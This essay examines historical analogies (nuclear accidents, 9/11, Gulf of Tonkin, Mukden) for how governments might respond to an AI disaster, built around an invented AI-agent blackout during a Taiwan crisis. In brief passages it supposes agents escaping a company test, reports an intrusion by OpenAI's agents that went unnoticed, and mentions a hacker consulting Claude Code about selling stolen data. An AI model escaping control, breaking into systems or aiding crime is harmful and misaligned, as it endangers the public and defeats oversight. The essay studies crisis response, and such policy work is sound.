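The *Hindenburg* is the standard example of an accident that ended a technology's use. The German airship caught fire while landing in New Jersey on 6 May 1937, killing 36 people, and newsreel cameras filmed it. Some of its officers suspected a bomb. The American and German inquiries found no evidence of one and thought an electrical discharge had probably ignited leaking hydrogen. Helium would not have burned, but the United States controlled nearly all of it and in 1938 refused to sell any to Nazi Germany. Aeroplanes were also about to take over the Atlantic route, so airships would probably have lost most of their passengers anyway. AI has no obvious replacement, so it is less likely to be abandoned suddenly.

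*The 9/11 Lesson for AI* (Lawson, 2026) collects several examples of current and former American officials using September 11 as an analogy for AI before the 25th anniversary of the attacks. The House Intelligence Committee quoted Ben Buchanan of Johns Hopkins University, who compared the challenge of AI to the "failure of imagination" that the 9/11 Commission had found. Philip Bobbitt, a former White House official, predicted an AI-designed cyberattack on infrastructure and an AI-assisted biological attack.

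Lawson replies that officials in the late 1990s were already imagining cyberattacks and biological terrorism, and had so many exotic threats in mind that they did not know which to concentrate on. Imagining more threats does not help anyone rank them, but President Bush had also received dozens of briefings that mentioned bin Laden, and it is hard to show that worry about computers crowded them out. Buchanan's more specific point, that private companies hold the most important information about AI, does not depend on the analogy.

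### Reactor construction after 1979 and 1986

The nuclear accidents are the best-studied of these precedents. On 28 March 1979, equipment failures and operators' mistakes caused a partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Csereklyei (2013), in *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy*, reports that the radiation released was well within health limits and that no study has found any harm to health. The accident still frightened people. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a nuclear accident, had opened two weeks earlier, and the authorities called for an evacuation because of a false radiation reading, then withdrew the call. The valve fault at Three Mile Island had also occurred 18 months earlier at another plant, Davis-Besse. Engineers had asked for a warning to go to all similar plants, but it was lost in the bureaucracy.

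The Chernobyl accident was far worse. On 26 April 1986, a reactor at the plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a badly planned test. The design was unstable at low power, and the operators had broken several safety rules. Radioactive material spread over much of Europe. Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, write that the Soviet government waited 36 hours before telling local residents. It acknowledged the accident publicly on 28 April, after Swedish monitors had detected the radiation.

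American companies cancelled nearly 100 reactor orders after Three Mile Island, according to a count that Csereklyei cites. They did not start building a new reactor for about thirty years. Researchers disagree about how much of this the accident caused and whether it had any effect abroad.

Csereklyei compared 31 countries from 1965 to 2009. She used each country's energy consumption and the reactor capacity it had started building the year before to predict how much it would start each year, then tested whether construction fell short after each accident. Three Mile Island had a strong effect in the United States but none that she could detect worldwide. For Chernobyl the coefficient was −0.82. She takes this to mean that countries would have started 82% more capacity each year without the accident, but because the model uses logarithms, the exact figure is e^0.82, or about 2.3 times as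 much. When she allows for a general downward trend, the coefficient shrinks to −0.54, which implies about 1.7 times as much.

These estimates are less reliable than they look. For each country, Csereklyei ran 30,504 versions of the model, each with different assumptions about how long the accidents' effects lasted, and kept the version that fitted best, which makes it easier to find an effect where there was none. She acknowledges that some results for single countries are highly questionable, such as a lasting effect in China and Russia from a 1969 accident at Lucens, a small Swiss reactor. In at least half of the country-years in her data, nobody started a reactor, so percentage changes are hard to interpret.

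Other estimates are larger. Csereklyei summarizes a 2012 study by Fuhrmann, which found that both accidents significantly reduced construction. *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, associates Three Mile Island with a 72% fall in construction worldwide. It adds that countries were over 90% less likely to build nuclear plants after Chernobyl than before, but it does not name the analysis behind either figure. The 72% figure conflicts with Csereklyei's result, possibly because construction starts were already falling worldwide from 1977. Anyone who simply compared the years before and after 1979 would blame Three Mile Island for a decline that had begun earlier.

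### Were American orders already falling?

Koomey and Hultman (2011) point out that American companies placed their last order for a reactor in 1978, the year before the Three Mile Island accident, and eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. Hultman and Koomey (2013) add that 40% of all American cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident.

The main trouble was that people were using less electricity than the power companies had planned for. Demand had grown by about 7% a year until the early 1970s, but after the oil crises of 1973 and 1979 growth fell to around 3%. Power companies normally want 15–20% more capacity than peak demand requires, and by 1975 they had 35% more. Interest rates then rose to about 20% between 1979 and 1981, which made it very expensive to borrow for a plant that would earn nothing for years.

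Koomey and Hultman accept that the rules introduced after the accident raised costs and delayed reactors already under construction. They also think the accident damaged the industry's credibility, since it had assured people this could not happen. But they judge that the other causes together mattered more to the lack of new orders. Although 60% of cancellations came after 1979, companies still had too much capacity and expensive loans then, so the timing does not refute their view.

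Three Mile Island probably worsened a decline that had already begun. AI companies in 2026 are in a different position. According to Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, planners at these companies expect AI to be hard to slow down after a catastrophe because so much of the economy now depends on building data centres. If they are right, an AI accident like Three Mile Island would lead to stricter rules but not to a thirty-year halt. This forecast could fail if investors had already lost confidence for other reasons.

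### Who made use of Chernobyl

Makarin and colleagues find that growth in the number of nuclear plants fell immediately and permanently after Chernobyl, mostly in democracies. They suggest that fossil-fuel industries exploited public fear. In the United States, these industries gave more money to politicians after Chernobyl, and members of Congress who received such donations became more likely to vote against nuclear power only after the accident. Newspapers that carried more fossil-fuel advertising began to publish more anti-nuclear articles. In Britain, members of Parliament sponsored by mining unions spoke against nuclear power much more often than before, but did not speak more about other safety issues.

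Qian (2023), in *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, adds that the slowdown came through construction delays and was larger in democracies with large fossil-fuel reserves. Donors may partly have been rewarding politicians who were turning against nuclear power anyway, but this explains the British comparison less well.

Estimates of the harm done by the slowdown depend on guesses about what would have happened otherwise. Reason's *Nuclear Power Saves Lives* (2025) reports that the panic led to nearly 400 fewer plants than projected. But projections from years of rapid growth would also have missed the weak demand and high interest rates. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* treats the accident as only one factor in the industry's decline. Makarin and colleagues estimate that the extra air pollution from having fewer plants led to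 the loss of 318 million years of life worldwide, but warn readers not to take the number literally. They also found that countries kept old reactors running past their planned retirement, and such reactors have more accidents. A public reaction against a dangerous technology can therefore leave people relying on its least safe versions. AI companies might likewise keep using old systems if new rules applied only to new ones.

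### When disasters led to cooperation

Within five months of Chernobyl, governments had adopted two treaties, one on giving early notice of nuclear accidents and one on helping the countries affected. Radioactive fallout had crossed borders, and nobody could dispute where it came from. The International Atomic Energy Agency already had staff who could draft a treaty, and the Soviet Union was a member.

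Three Mile Island led to no treaty, because it had harmed nobody abroad and the United States could change its own rules. But later in 1979 the American nuclear industry set up an institute to inspect plants and compare their performance. The institute became the model for a worldwide association after Chernobyl.

Governments could not agree on how the covid-19 pandemic had begun. In December 2021 they decided to negotiate a pandemic agreement, but they adopted it only in 2025, without the United States. The dispute over the origin was one obstacle. Others included quarrels over vaccines and the sharing of virus samples. These few cases do not prove that countries must agree on a cause before they can cooperate, but an attack by AI agents of unknown origin would resemble covid-19 more than Chernobyl in this respect.

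AI governance researchers have drawn heavily on nuclear history. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 such works, which cover the early control of a new technology, international security, international institutions and domestic safety rules. Critics object that AI is software with many uses, is developed by private companies, and is much harder to monitor than uranium. Hatz answers that a comparison between very different cases can still be useful, because it can supply concepts such as deterrence, show what would not work, or make radical proposals respectable.

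Her best example of a warning is the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it, apparently because it saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Some researchers conclude that a country behind in AI would reject any agreement that made its rival's lead permanent.

Hatz's defence works well for scholars who have time to look for differences, but officials dealing with a blackout need to know who caused it, and none of her four groups of studies is about that. Most analogies for AI are meant to explain what kind of thing it is, and would be little help in finding out whose agents had broken into a power company. Hatz cites a 2023 survey by Maas to show how varied these analogies are, with writers comparing AI to fire, climate change, the human brain and first contact with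 aliens.

### An invented incident

Suppose that one January, China has begun stopping ships bound for Taiwan, and American warships are heading there. On Monday night the power fails in three states in the American Midwest, leaving 20 million people in the cold. By Tuesday afternoon engineers have established that AI agents entered the control systems of several power companies and opened circuit breakers at dozens of substations. The agents ran on rented computers in four countries, using a modified Chinese open-weight model. Nobody claims responsibility. The power stays off for six days, and by Thursday officials have counted 90 deaths.

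The Chinese military could have sent the agents, but so could a criminal gang or a third country that wanted the two powers to fight. The agents could also have escaped from a test at a company in either country, and the company might not know. In the Hugging Face case, Axios cites a Reuters report that OpenAI did not notice what its agents were doing until after the FBI had heard about the break-in.

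The Chinese model is weak evidence that the Chinese government was behind the attack, because anyone can download the model. Curi describes a recent theft of data from South Korean banks in which a hacker, allegedly from China, used tools based on Chinese models and then asked Claude Code, an American product, where to sell the data.

Suppose the president's advisers think of Pearl Harbor. They connect the blackout with the ships near Taiwan and expect a second attack within hours. Some evidence supports them. In February 2024, American agencies warned that Chinese state hackers had hidden in the networks of American power, water and transport companies, apparently to be able to disrupt them in a crisis. China denies this. James Wirtz's version of the analogy also fits, since he expected a weaker state to disable American networks briefly while it seized something nearby.

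The advisers recommend disabling Chinese military networks before the next attack. This might protect the American fleet if China caused the blackout. If it didn't, Chinese commanders would see their communications fail while American warships approached, and would have good reason to think the United States had started a war. Wirtz's version also gives the advisers a way to test their suspicion. A blackout would help China take Taiwan only if Chinese troops moved while it lasted, so if satellites show no landing ships loading by Wednesday, the advisers should become less sure that China was responsible.

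Advisers who think of Three Mile Island would ask which company had lost control of its agents. They would tell every developer of such agents to search its records, stop its internal tests and report within hours. If the agents had escaped from a test, this might be the fastest way to discover this and shut them down. If China had sent them, the search would do little harm, but the advisers might neglect the other power companies whose networks Chinese hackers had already entered. A company whose records showed that the agents were its own would have to decide whether to admit it during a national emergency, and its lawyers might advise it to wait.

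Although everyone can see that the blackout is real, the Gulf of Tonkin becomes a relevant precedent on Wednesday, when an intelligence agency reports that it has intercepted Chinese officers discussing "the success in the Midwest". In 1964, officials mistook intercepted messages about salvage work for reports of a battle. An adviser who remembered this would ask for the officers' original words and the time of the conversation, because they might have been discussing news of the blackout. The adviser would also recommend keeping the fleet where it was in the meantime. If China were behind the blackout, this delay could give it several valuable days.

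Under all three analogies, it would make sense to disconnect the affected control systems, alert other power companies, search AI companies' records and telephone Beijing. Of the steps the advisers consider, disabling Chinese networks depends most on knowing reliably who was responsible.

### What would decide between the analogies

What follows is a forecast. It relies on earlier cases and experiments, and nobody has tested it on a real AI disaster.

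The number of deaths would probably affect how strongly people reacted more than whom they blamed. The Three Mile Island accident killed nobody and still changed American regulation. In February 2021 a winter storm cut off power to millions of people in Texas, and the state later counted 246 deaths. Few people looked for a foreign enemy, because the storm was an obvious cause. An incident caused by AI agents would have no such visible cause, so a high death toll would create pressure to punish somebody before anyone knew who was responsible.

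If the hypothetical blackout happened when tensions with a rival country were high, Americans would have an obvious suspect. American officials suspected Iraq of the 1998 intrusions largely because a war with Iraq seemed near. If the blackout happened when tensions were low, Americans would be more likely to suspect the AI industry first, especially after the Hugging Face intrusion. The evidence in the power companies' computers could be identical in both cases.

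Who spoke first would also matter. Gomez's experiment suggests that the order in which people hear the facts can change how strongly they suspect a country. A Pentagon spokesman who opened with the 2024 warning about Chinese hackers would start a different discussion from an AI company that announced it was checking its own tests. Many possible speakers would have interests to protect. A power company with poor security would rather blame a foreign army than its own carelessness, and a developer that could not account for some of its AI agents would have a motive to mention foreign hackers.

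If Robert Jervis was right that early personal experiences weigh heavily on leaders, September 11 should matter a lot to many American officials. Donald Trump was in New York that day. Vice President JD Vance had just turned 17, and later served in Iraq as a marine. But Vance has said that he was lied to about that war, so an AI incident might remind him of either the attack or the false intelligence that followed. A leader's age helps predict which events they remember, but not what they learned from them.

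### Rehearsing "the day after"

After a disaster, people may also follow scripts that others wrote beforehand. On 9 October 2026 Curi reported that senior executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through what would happen after an AI catastrophe. They thought the most likely event was a large cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many people in the industry told Curi that they expected a major event within six to 12 months, but Curi does not say how they arrived at that estimate.

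The executives were preparing mainly for anger at their companies. They assumed that Democrats would do well in the November elections and move quickly to shut AI down after a disaster. Their planning focused on educating members of Congress, because the companies wanted to influence the laws that politicians would turn to afterwards. OpenAI said its exercises were meant to prepare it for a range of circumstances and that it did not treat the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

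Five days later, Lawson (2026) argued in *The Day After 2* that the companies were repeating a script from thirty years of debate about cyberattacks. In this script, a catastrophe is certain, the public will panic, and Washington will act only afterwards unless fear of the scenario persuades it to act sooner. Journalists then treat important people's worry as evidence of the danger.

The phrase comes from *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that 100 million Americans watched. In the 1990s the research organization RAND used the name for a planning method and a series of cyber war games. In one game, published in 1996, Iran launched devastating cyberattacks on the United States and its own neighbours during a Middle East crisis. Lawson writes that in the actual war with Iran in 2026, cyberattacks had so far been the least effective of Iran's responses.

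Lawson says that it is important to prepare for an uncertain future, but he objects that a company can use an exercise as marketing, by telling Congress a story that benefits the company. Curi's report supports him. A firm whose main aim was to limit the damage from a blackout would need to spend much of its time with power companies and hospitals, though the companies in the report may also have technical plans that Curi's sources did not mention. Lawson's point about panic fits less well, because the executives feared a political revolt, and people can be very angry without panicking.

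The scenario was also familiar before the companies' plans became public. In February, Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) devoted a newsletter to an AI cyberattack that could shut down hospitals and black out cities. Such scenarios can influence how people interpret smaller events. On 23 October, Lawson (2026), in *The Rhetoric of AI Panic*, criticized a post by the AI researcher Gary Marcus headlined "U.S. banks are taking hits from AI agents". The post combined a rise in AI agents opening bank account pages with reports of cyberattacks. An agent that logs in to a bank account may be working for a thief, but it may also be running an errand for the customer.

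The case for rehearsing is still strong, because it is much better to learn about problems in an exercise than during an incident. People lose time if they have to find the right telephone numbers during a blackout, and the Hugging Face staff discovered midway through an investigation that leading American models would not analyse the intruder's records. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) describes an earlier exercise in which federal officials, AI companies and security firms practised together. Participants said that an attack on an AI system would require different procedures from an ordinary hack.

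An exercise can also become a misleading precedent, as Eligible Receiver seems to have done before the 1998 intrusions. Organizers of an AI exercise could reduce this danger by running the same blackout scenario several times with a different cause each time, including a test that escaped from one of the participating companies. If China or a terrorist group is responsible in every run, participants will practise reaching that conclusion as well as responding to the blackout.

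Rehearsals may have their greatest effect on legislation. Supporters of the 1958 education law succeeded partly because they had proposals ready when Sputnik frightened their opponents. After an AI disaster, Congress would probably start with existing bills, such as the proposed kill switch, a pause in advanced development or a ban on superintelligence. One Democratic aide told Curi that the parties could work together in a real crisis, as they had during the 2008 financial crisis and covid-19. In both cases Congress acted quickly and spent heavily on rescuing companies, so AI companies might hope for the same treatment.

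### Which precedents Beijing would use

If Washington blamed China for the hypothetical blackout, Chinese officials would probably cite earlier accusations that proved false, such as the *Yinhe* affair and the claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, which Global Times has already used in this way. They could also point out that the AI agents in the Hugging Face intrusion belonged to an American company.

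If the blackout struck Shanghai instead, and Washington said that an American company's test had gone wrong, many Chinese people would think of the bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade. They would also have more recent reasons for suspicion, since in October 2025 China's security ministry accused the National Security Agency of hacking the centre that keeps the country's official time, and warned that such an attack could disrupt communications and power supplies. Even an honest American explanation might therefore persuade hardly anyone.

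American commentators might call an AI disaster that began in a Chinese laboratory "China's Chernobyl", as some did with covid-19 in 2020. Chinese leaders would hear a comparison with the Soviet government, which hid the accident and collapsed five years later. That would make it harder for them to admit a mistake, even though other countries would need them to do so early.

The 2001 collision near Hainan island is a more hopeful precedent, because China and the United States settled the immediate crisis even though each blamed the other for the collision. A Chinese fighter jet and an American spy plane collided, killing the Chinese pilot, and the damaged American plane landed on the island without permission. China released the American crew after 11 days in return for a letter in which the United States said it was "very sorry" for the death and the landing but did not accept responsibility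 for the collision.

An analogy to a much older event could be more dangerous. On 18 September 1931 Japanese officers set off an explosion on a Japanese-owned railway near Mukden, now Shenyang, and blamed Chinese soldiers. Japan used the incident as a pretext to seize Manchuria. Chinese cities still sound air-raid sirens on the anniversary. In 1950 Truman remembered Manchuria as an aggression that nobody had stopped, but a Chinese official could remember that the accuser had staged the attack. If an American president blamed China on the first day of the blackout, with warships already on their way to Taiwan, that official might conclude that Washington had caused the blackout itself to start a war.
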